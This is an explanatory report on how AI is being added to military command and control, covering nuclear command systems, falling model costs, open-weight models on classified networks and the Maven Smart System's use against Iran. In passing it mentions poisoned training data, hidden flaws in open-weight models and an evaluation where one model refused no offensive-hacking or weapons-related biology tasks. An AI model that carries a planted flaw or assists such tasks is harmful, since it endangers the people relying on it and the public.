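# Falling barriers to integrating AI into military command and control systems

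## Command systems and the claim that AI is easier to add

Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and technical systems through which military commanders understand a situation, decide what to do and direct their forces. It includes headquarters, radios, maps, databases, satellites and the working habits of a staff. Armed forces have used computers in these systems since the 1950s. In recent years they have begun to add artificial intelligence (AI) that can label images, search reports and draft plans. The nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) differ a good deal in how far they have gone. They also have to command nuclear weapons, under much stricter requirements, so AI could become easy to add to conventional command systems but stay hard to add to nuclear ones.

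### From sensor to order

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) defines command and control (C2) as the authority and direction that a commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, breaks that definition into five questions: who commands, which forces, when, where and how. AI applies mostly to "how", which means collecting data, processing it into a usable form, and sending the decision to the forces.

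Suppose a drone flying over a road at night films a line of vehicles and sends the video by radio to a ground station. An analyst there thinks they are probably trucks, but three have the outline of missile launchers. The analyst compares the video with yesterday's satellite photograph and an intercepted radio call, then writes a short report on what the vehicles appear to be, where and when they were seen, and how sure the analyst is. An intelligence officer adds the report to the headquarters' shared map. The operations staff work out which of their units could reach the launchers, who else is near the road and whether a strike would be lawful, then give the commander two or three proposed plans, known as courses of action. The commander picks one, an artillery battery is ordered to fire, and the drone turns back to observe the result.

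Every step involves waiting. The Congressional Research Service cites defense officials who said the process took several days, while commanders in future wars might have only hours, minutes or even seconds. Part of the delay arises because the US Army, Navy and Air Force each built their own tactical networks, and the Army's could not exchange data with the other two.

American doctrine often describes the same chain as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), which the strategist John Boyd first developed to explain air combat in the Korean War. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) uses the loop to sort decision-support systems, which gather, rank or summarise information, or propose options, but leave the decision to a person. TITAN, a ground station that collects and displays battlefield data, helps with observing and orienting. Thunderforge, a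 Defense Department prototype for military planning, drafts courses of action and so influences the decide step. Systems that propose options deserve more suspicion, since a commander may never learn which options the software left out.

### What nuclear command adds

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, support the leader's decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 gives an estimate of about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space for the American version. Nobody designed these parts as a whole, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades, one programme at a time.

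A report moves through NC3 much as it does through an ordinary headquarters, but with far less time. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could already reach the United States in under thirty minutes. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile within minutes of launch, and ground radars detect it later in its flight. Warning staff compare the two detections, the president confers with advisers, and any order to fire goes out as a short message to missile silos, bombers and submarines.

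In the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Department of Defense named five essential functions for this machinery:

1. Detection, warning and attack characterisation: noticing a launch and working out what kind of attack it is.
2. Adaptive nuclear planning: changing strike plans as the situation changes.
3. Decision-making conferencing: bringing the president and advisers together, wherever they happen to be.
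4. Receiving and executing presidential orders.
5. Enabling the management and direction of forces.

All five must work at all times, including during and after a nuclear attack. The list is still the latest from a formal posture review, because the department chose in 2026 to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). A different five (situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction, and force management) come from a 2020 Pentagon handbook, though some authors credit them to the 2022 review.

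Nuclear command and control must be designed to meet two competing demands, known as the always/never requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the first demand positive control, which ensures that weapons work exactly as ordered, and the second negative control, which ensures that nobody can use them without explicit presidential authority.

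Some equipment serves only the "always" or only the "never" half of the requirement. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, a missile-launched transmitter that the United States developed in 1961, served "always". It was designed to broadcast launch codes if leaders could no longer send them any other way. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised arming of a weapon, serve "never". Many changes, including changes to software, help one half at the other's expense. A quicker warning gives the president more time to respond, but if the warning is false, everyone else has less time to catch the mistake.

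Hays recounts two false warnings of a Soviet attack, one caused by a training tape in 1979 and the other by a failed computer chip in 1980. Both came from ordinary computer systems without machine learning, and both led nuclear forces to go to a higher state of alert. The United States looks for confirmation of a warning from two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, a practice called dual phenomenology.

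Some NC3 systems are used only for nuclear missions, but most also support conventional ones, according to the US Government Accountability Office, as cited in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). AI could therefore be added to a system with a nuclear role for conventional purposes.

### Three kinds of software under one name

People in this field use "AI" for at least three kinds of software, and the differences bear directly on "always" and "never".

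The oldest is automation with rules that people wrote by hand. A major early example is the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, an air defence network that the United States began after an aircraft brought back radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. MIT Lincoln Laboratory was founded for the project. Radars sent their readings to large computers, which combined them with weather reports and other data. An operator could give an aircraft an identification number by pointing a light gun at it on the screen, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains. SAGE's centres directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards intruders. Work started in 1951, and the system was fully deployed in 1963. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* lists hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, while the museum counts 23 linked sites. SAGE took more money and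 people than the Manhattan Project, and by the time it was complete the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles.

Engineers wrote SAGE's rules in advance rather than having the system learn them from data, so someone reading the program could in principle find out why it had handled a radar return as it did. Missile warning still works largely this way. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that early-warning systems use "rule-based AI" to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. They add that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

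In machine learning, by contrast, the software derives its rules from data. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out a missile launcher under a camouflage net in a blurred photograph, but a program can adjust millions of internal numbers over thousands of labelled photographs until its answers mostly match the labels. When the input is an image or video, this is called computer vision. Nobody can read the resulting rule, so planners cannot inspect it beforehand and know how it will treat a case that no one has tried. Mishra and Reiner describe the older systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but this does not quite distinguish them from machine learning, since a trained image classifier can be just as repeatable.

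Large language models (LLMs) are machine learning models trained on large amounts of text, which lets them summarise, answer questions, write code and operate other software. They appeal to headquarters because so much of what a staff produces is text, including reports, estimates, plans and orders. SAGE could only do air defence, while the same LLM can summarise an intercepted message and draft a supply plan. This flexibility makes it easier to try an LLM on a new task, but it also makes it harder to test the model for every task someone might give it.

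### The claim

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that AI has become easier to add to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, with sponsorship from the State Department's arms control bureau. They said that American and other NC3 systems had used various AI techniques since the Cold War. They added that new advances had broadened the opportunities for using these techniques and that "barriers have significantly decreased".

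That last phrase has no footnote, price or list of barriers to support it. It appears as background in the description of the research design. The study then used workshops, roundtables and a tabletop exercise to examine what might go wrong once states had added AI. It asserted that barriers had fallen but did not measure the change, which is ordinary practice for a premise in a study of risks.

The first part of the claim, that AI has been in NC3 since the Cold War, is true only if hand-written automation counts as AI, as it does in IST's usage. Long experience with such software is weak evidence about newer kinds, and Wehsener and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how large a part machine learning already played in early warning. They published in February 2023, whereas every programme in Drinkall's table of American decision-support awards that use or may use LLMs dates from May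 2024 or later. If barriers were already low in early 2023, something other than those awards had lowered them.

Wehsener and colleagues were more specific about where AI might go. They named four areas of use, and the attraction is different in each.

Signal detection, which includes early warning, has the longest history of automation. Machine learning might make warning faster and more precise, and it could let sensors watch a target for long periods with less human attention. It can also search large, messy datasets from different sensors for departures from an adversary's normal behaviour, such as preparations to move nuclear weapons or invade a neighbour. The danger is that analysts and leaders often see only the output, so they cannot tell which data produced it or whether an adversary has tampered with the data to mislead the system.

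Decision-support systems are meant to give the chain of command better information sooner. They can take processed sensor data and recommend targets or changes in force posture. In the paper's assessment, American NC3 used AI for decision support to process and present information, not to automate decisions. The paper places Russia's Perimeter, a retaliation system that may be capable of full automation, at the most automated end of the same category.

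Target identification comes between deciding and acting. AI can already pick out possible targets and weigh factors such as weather, defences and likely civilian casualties. This is most attractive to a state that wants to retarget quickly during a war instead of working from a fixed list, because fixed lists work worst for targets that move, especially mobile launchers.

The fourth area, implementation, means getting the decision to the weapons. It receives the least discussion of the four, mainly a suggestion that AI might shorten the time a signal takes to pass through the system, probably in the parts that move packets of data. Saltini and colleagues make a better case for AI here. During an attack, when some links are down and an adversary is interfering with others, the system has to keep finding a route for the order, and people cannot do that as fast as machines.

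These are strong reasons to want AI, but the barriers to adding it could still be high. The same paper reports concern in all nuclear states about "jumping" to AI where it might be unnecessary or inappropriate.

### Five barriers and a ladder

To test the claim, one has to ask which barriers. There are at least five, and they need not fall together.

Model cost is the price of training a capable model or using one that someone else has trained. For SAGE, the US government had to pay for nearly everything, including a new laboratory. A ministry that can adapt a commercial model does not have to fund all of the development itself. Computing hardware is a separate barrier, because the model needs machines to run on, and a ship or a bunker may have limited power and no internet connection. Progress in the commercial market can lower both barriers without any action by a defence ministry.

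Data and connections to old systems remain harder problems. The services' incompatible networks are one example, and NC3 is a more difficult one. Hays notes that many American NC3 components began as analog technology and are only now moving to digital designs. Engineers have to replace ageing parts without switching the system off. Digital replacement does create an opportunity to add AI, and the budget is large. The Congressional Research Service cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise American NC3 from 2025 to 2034. China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to work around, which Saltini and colleagues think allows it to adopt new technology faster. The difficulty of integration therefore depends on the country, whatever happens to the price of a model. Military training data also remain scarce compared with commercial data.

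A system needs formal security approval, called accreditation, before it can run on a military network. Officials reviewing an AI system have new risks to consider, such as poisoned training data, and Mishra and Reiner expect that an AI system at the centre of military operations will attract attackers. Deployment may have to wait for better protection.

The last barrier is people and procedures. Staffs need training, doctrine has to change, and someone has to be able to tell a good system from a bad one. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers' unfamiliarity with AI kept them from working out how to evaluate it. Some of this barrier is deliberate. A human in the loop, meaning a rule that a person must take a positive action before a given step happens, slows the process, and the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions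 critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Lowering that barrier would hardly count as progress the way cheaper computing does.

A plan to add AI and a working system can sound alike in a speech, so it helps to distinguish six stages of adoption: stated interest, research, contract, test, fielding, and use in operations. The Department of Defense's 2022 review mentioned "advanced decision support technology" for NC3 but named no product or supplier, so it counts as stated interest. Research means that scientists are working on a method, which may never leave the laboratory. The Thunderforge award of March 2025 was a contract, which shows that the government committed money but not that the software works. According to Drinkall, Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the department was evaluating LLMs in simulated conflicts, which counts as a test. Fielding means that ordinary units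 have the system and know how to use it. Use in operations means that commanders rely on it for real missions, as they do on missile-warning software every day.

Systems can skip stages of adoption, particularly in wartime, and militaries can abandon them. There is also less public evidence for the later stages. Ministers announce interest freely and companies advertise contracts, but operational use often stays secret, above all in nuclear forces, so the absence of reported use is weak evidence that a system is not in use. A system also needs separate placements for conventional and nuclear command, even when the software is identical, because we can infer very little from its permission to help an artillery staff about whether it may help a president decide if a warning is real.

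## Why the cost of capable AI has fallen

Model cost is the only one of the five barriers with publicly listed prices. Companies such as OpenAI publish what they charge for the use of their models per token, a fragment of a word. The price per token is a poor guide on its own, because this year's models can do things that last year's could not, and some generate far more text to reach an answer. A better measure holds performance fixed and tracks over time what it costs to run the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a given test.

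### The price of a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman found that this cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. After four such quarters, 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original cost remains, so the same performance becomes roughly 13 times cheaper every year.

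Suppose a defence ministry pays $1,000,000 a year to have a model sort and summarise intelligence reports. If the work stays the same and the price falls at Roodman's average rate, the annual bill drops to about $77,000 after one year and $5,900 after two, by which point the ministry probably no longer thinks about the model's price.

Some prices fell much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop by the paper's calculation. At 13-fold a year, the price would have dropped only about 47-fold over 18 months.

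Most of the difference between the o3 example and the 13-fold figure comes from the starting date. Roodman and Bye found that when a model has just reached a level of performance, the cost of that level falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, and the o3 example starts at about the time the level was first reached. Eighteen months at the early rate would cut the cost of a score about 650-fold, which is close to what happened. The example also compares only two chosen points, while the 13-fold figure is an average over many scores, including old ones.

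At those rates, a military buyer who waited six months would save nearly 90% of the price of a new AI capability, but only about half the price of a two-year-old one.

The decline has also been uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Benchmark questions are also complete and have one right answer, unlike the intelligence reports a military staff works with, which may be vague, out of date or planted by the enemy. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price of useful AI help in a headquarters has very likely fallen too, but not necessarily 13-fold a year.

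Other researchers arrive at lower numbers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived prices with test scores in science, mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper a year. (An older estimate from Epoch AI ran from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the milestone, so the estimates have at least become less wild.)

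*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a price index of the kind statisticians use for computers. It covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman tracks only the cheapest model at each score. From January 2025 to July 2026, quality-adjusted list prices per token fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error (roughly 10% to 59%). The prices of individual models, tracked from month to month, fell by only about 7% a year.

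Applied to the same $1,000,000 workload, these rates give very different bills:

| What the estimate follows | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed score (Roodman) | 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| Price at a fixed score, high estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Price at a fixed score, low estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 |
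| List prices per token, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 40% | $600,000 | $360,000 |
| List price per token of one unchanged model (Zhu) | 7% | $930,000 | $870,000 |

The last row matters most for armed forces. In Zhu's data, the cost of capability fell because new models offered more for a similar price, while the prices of old models mostly stayed the same. A headquarters that gets one model accredited and keeps it for five years would see little of the saving. To benefit, an armed force has to be able to swap models quickly, which depends on its own approval procedures.

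### Where the savings come from

Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Inference gets cheaper when a model uses fewer calculations to produce the same answer, when each calculation costs less, or when the seller takes a smaller profit.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the effects of hardware, competition and algorithms using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price trend for these models should therefore reflect technical progress more than shrinking profits. After adjusting for the fall in chip prices, the researchers found a remaining improvement of about 3-fold per year, the largest of the three effects, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense.

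Better training accounts for much of the fall in cost. With cleaner data and better methods, developers can match an older model's score with a smaller model, which needs less computation per token. Developers also reduce computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were among the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, though those in their sample also tended to be newer and may have had other improvements.

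Distillation is a cheaper way to produce a capable model. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to reproduce the answers. The small model learns faster from these answers than it would from scratch. It may do worse on unusual cases, which is a drawback in war, but only a small model can run on the hardware that fits in a vehicle.

Rounding a model's parameters also makes it less expensive to run. Each parameter is a number, and for years it was normal to store each one in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16 values, but large models often lose only a little accuracy when rounded this far. A chip has to fetch parameters from memory for every token it produces, so storing them in a quarter of the bits cuts the data it fetches to about a quarter. The loss of accuracy varies with the model and the task, and published scores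 may be for the full version, so a military buyer should test the rounded one.

Chips also perform more calculations per dollar and have faster memory than before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because it depends more on memory and the links between chips than on calculations per second.

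In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies run at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines would not benefit from such a subsidy, because it pays the full cost of chips, power and staff. The comparison of open-weight models partly answers the objection, because their prices also fell steeply and the companies that host them have less reason to sell below cost.

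### One model for many tasks

The other large saving comes from needing less hand-labeled training data. Until recently, a staff that wanted software to find every mention of bridge damage in its field reports had to build a training set first. If that took 5,000 reports, and each took three minutes to mark up, analysts with security clearances would spend 250 hours to produce a program that could find only bridge damage. To find fuel shortages as well, someone would have to go through the reports again.

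A large language model has learned from general text what a bridge is and how people describe a broken one. The staff can write its instructions in ordinary language, add a few examples, and revise them the next day. They still need marked reports to check its answers against, but 200 might be enough for a first test, and marking them takes ten hours. The developer has paid for the expensive training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, most of them outside defence.

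General models reduce the need for labelled data much less when the data rarely appear in public. They are trained on many news reports but few sonar recordings, so software that interprets military sensor data still depends on labelled military examples. Nuclear early warning is the extreme case, because no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack exist and engineers have to rely on tests and simulations. The drop in data costs therefore helps the parts of a headquarters that work with text far more than the parts that watch for missiles.

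### Open weights on a closed network

A closed model's parameters normally stay on the developer's machines, and users send and receive text over the internet. This does not work on a classified network, which has no internet connection. The developer can install a copy in a secure government data centre, but the government then depends on the developer's consent and terms.

A technician can download an open-weight model, check the files, carry them into a secure building on a disk and load them onto the machines there. Queries stay inside the building, so the developer cannot see them, and it cannot change or withdraw the model. The staff can also train the model further on classified documents without showing them to any company. This appeals to states that have no leading AI developer of their own, but the Chinese military uses open models too.

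The developer also loses control over what people do with the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. A military planner may well prefer a model that does not refuse, but so may an adversary, who can download the same files on the same day.

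The main drawback of open-weight models is that they lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones. An American headquarters might have to wait longer for a comparable model, because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It may not want to run one of those on a classified network, since nobody can rule out a hidden flaw by inspecting the parameters.

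The delay also depends on the skill. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a range of four to seven months on the institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a ten-month delay is short by the standards of military procurement.

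Whether a given unit can use such a model depends mostly on memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits needs about 15 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a good consumer graphics card. At 16 bits it would need 60 GB, which is too much for such a card. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits, so it takes several data-centre chips working together. The largest open-weight models are bigger still. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, so it would need about 1,400 GB at 4 bits.

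These figures cover only the parameters. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the documents and the number of users. A mixture of experts does little to reduce memory use, because all the experts must stay in memory even while most of them are idle. It mainly saves computation, which suits a data centre, but a ship or a bunker is likely to run short of memory.

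Smaller models have improved quickly. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any kind by a year or less. If that still holds, a brigade headquarters with one such card and no internet connection could run a model roughly as capable as the best of a year ago, which may be enough for a staff that wants summaries and first drafts.

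### Agents, scarce chips and secure buildings

The best AI, however, keeps getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning before they answered. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on a set of puzzles. Agents, which work through a task in many steps and operate other software, cost more with every step.

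Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* examines whether capable models will remain expensive to run. Developers now teach models new abilities largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for success. Much of the gain comes from the model learning to make good use of longer outputs and more calls to other software, which add to the cost of running it. But once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of running a model at that level falls rapidly, so the burden may not last.

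The price of AI that can do a fixed task falls over time, but the best available performance gets more expensive, so a ministry's spending depends on which it wants. A model that could summarise supply reports well enough in 2025 is still good enough for that task. Planning against an opponent is different because the opponent can buy a better model too, so a commander may end up spending more on AI every year even as the price of every fixed ability falls.

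Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data neither established a decline nor ruled one out. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's estimate of the cheapest route depends on, so Zhu does not claim to have tested that estimate. None of these figures include the cost of the officer's time spent checking the output, which is not falling 13-fold.

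Hardware is another constraint. Epoch AI notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. An armed force that wants to run a trillion-parameter model on its own premises must compete with other buyers for these chips.

Classified work adds the cost of secure buildings. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Department of Defense, told a conference in September 2026 that computing was one of the department's biggest challenges. He said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, so it needs its own secure computing, which is "very expensive" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department wants Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, which would pay for government-owned, contractor-operated data centres, computing in the most important regions, and hardware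 in containers that can go to forces in the field.

The Department of Defense has requested $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*. That is nearly a fifth of what the Congressional Budget Office expects all of American NC3 to cost over ten years. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists a broader figure of $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion budget line for government-owned AI computing, which may overlap with the larger sums.

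Much of the money in these figures would go on supercomputers, and a unit that only wants to run an existing open-weight model on a classified network can start with far less. But the figures do show that training a model on classified data, or serving a very large one to an entire armed force, is still expensive even though the price of using a model has fallen.

Congress had not funded the plan when Mazol spoke. The $4.2 billion line depended entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The $46 billion was mandatory money, the kind such a bill would provide. According to MeriTalk, the department's budget proposal as a whole relied on $350 billion from reconciliation. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July 2026 leading Republicans on the committees that control spending had become less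 enthusiastic about the idea.

Lackey adds that the US military buys most of its command software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran had drained them. A separate emergency request for $87.6 billion contained no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and acknowledges the company's commercial interest in the funding. Still, a commander with no money left cannot buy even cheap software.

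*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in mid-October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for reconciliation money, in that case $50 billion for drones. AI Arsenal was then still at the "stated interest" stage of the adoption ladder, though it already had an exact price.

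## The Maven Smart System and its use against Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, gathers intelligence from many sources onto one map, marks possible targets and helps staff plan strikes on them. US forces have used it against Iran since the war began on 28 February 2026, so in conventional command it has reached the last stage of adoption, use in operations. It is also the best public example of a military adding AI to old systems while leaving most of them in place.

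### From a vision project to a program of record

Project Maven started in 2017 to address a narrow problem. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a commercial comparison in its detailed public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Computer vision could review imagery first, leaving analysts to check what it flagged.

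Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after its employees protested against military work. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

The original idea was simply to give soldiers the vision models, and it failed. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that the models could detect cars and people, but the staffs worked with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, and had no good way to take the detections in, Pirate Wires reports. Stanley concluded that the real issue was workflow. Palantir sells workflow software and benefits from that conclusion, but the history fits it, since the models worked years before the system around them did.

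The Maven Smart System moved from prototype to production in May 2024, when the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend it to thousands of users on the Joint Staff and in the Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The ceiling is the most the government may spend under the contract, so actual spending may be lower.

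Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Harper reports that James Mazol, a research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the increase to the war, but the number had grown about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after, so Maven was spreading at least as fast before the war. If the department spent the whole $1.3 billion on 100,000 users, the cost would be $13,000 per user through 2029, not counting sensors, networks and secure buildings.

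The number of users does not measure how much they use the software. A new licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets all personnel in the Marine Corps commands it covers get an account, and many of those accounts may go unused.

For most of its history, Maven depended on temporary arrangements. In 2022 the Defense Department split it between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, took the vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office was to take the rest. Congress then failed to pass a budget on time, and the stopgap law it passed instead provided no money for the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

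On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo directing that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record has its own continuing budget line, which makes it more secure. The memo also gave the Chief Digital and AI Office oversight of the whole system. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system called the Joint Fires Network, well above Maven's entire contract ceiling.

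The department wants Maven to be a core part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its plan to connect the services' incompatible networks. That plan is much less mature than Maven. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework to guide the plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

### How Maven adds AI to older systems

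In the earlier example of missile launchers on a road at night, the drone video, satellite photograph and intercepted radio call might each have been in a different system before Maven, and an analyst might have had to carry printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cukor has an obvious interest in making the old process sound bad, but the systems did use incompatible formats.

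Maven deals with them in layers.

The first layer is the data connectors, which are programs that read records from old systems and translate them into a common format. The old systems do not have to change, and their operators can carry on as before. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

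The next layer, the ontology, is a shared data layer that maps records from many databases to real things such as units, aircraft and targets. The same cargo plane may appear as a transponder code in a flight tracker, a tail number in a maintenance database and a row in a fuel table. The ontology links all three records to one aircraft. A user who clicks on it can see where it is, whether it is fit to fly and how much fuel it has, without knowing that the data come from three sources.

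People have to decide which records belong to which thing and keep those records current. If a database lists a building as a barracks ten years after the soldiers left, the ontology will pass the mistake to every tool that uses it.

Maven restricts access to protect military secrets. It runs on separate unclassified, secret and top secret networks, and Marines can get accounts only on the networks they are already allowed to use. Sharing information with allies requires further permission. A feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure tracks the rules on what foreign partners may see, processes requests and sends out what the rules allow.

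The system can display the vision models' results only after this step. The models search live drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to check the label. If a target labeled as a launcher is real, for example, the user can select it and see which aircraft or artillery could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

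Stanley said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, according to a statement quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A platform that began as an addition to older software can evidently displace some of it, although the underlying sensors and databases stay.

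Large language models were added last and query the same data. A Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform connects them to Maven. An officer could in principle ask in plain English which launchers have moved since yesterday and which units could reach them before dawn. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that LLMs can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. One tool answers questions about uploaded documents, another lets staff set up assistants with their own data, and a third lets people build LLM functions without writing code.

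Much of this description comes from Palantir's unpublished documents and demonstrations, one of which showed features still in the planning stage in 2023. These sources are good evidence of which tools exist but only weakly support claims about how well the tools work.

The layers reduce the work needed to add each further tool. Suppose a command has 100 databases and wants 30 tools, and each tool needs data from ten of them. If every tool makes its own connections, engineers must build 300. With a shared layer, they build 100 connectors once and then one link from each tool to the layer, for a total of 130. The first tool requires 101 connections instead of ten, but each later tool requires only one, so the shared layer needs fewer connections in total from the twelfth tool onward.

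A new tool may also be able to use the platform's existing access rules and security approval, which would reduce the work of accreditation. These savings depend on someone having already paid for the first 100 connectors.

Palantir says that customers can add other companies' products in the same way. In 2024 Shannon Clark, its head of defence growth, said the company wanted to be able to integrate any new sensor or AI capability that came online "tomorrow". Replacing Maven's language model has been slower. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its Claude model has supplied Maven's LLM functions. When the department fell out with Anthropic in 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had depended on a single vendor and could not easily turn on other models, because integrating them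 with classified systems takes so much work.

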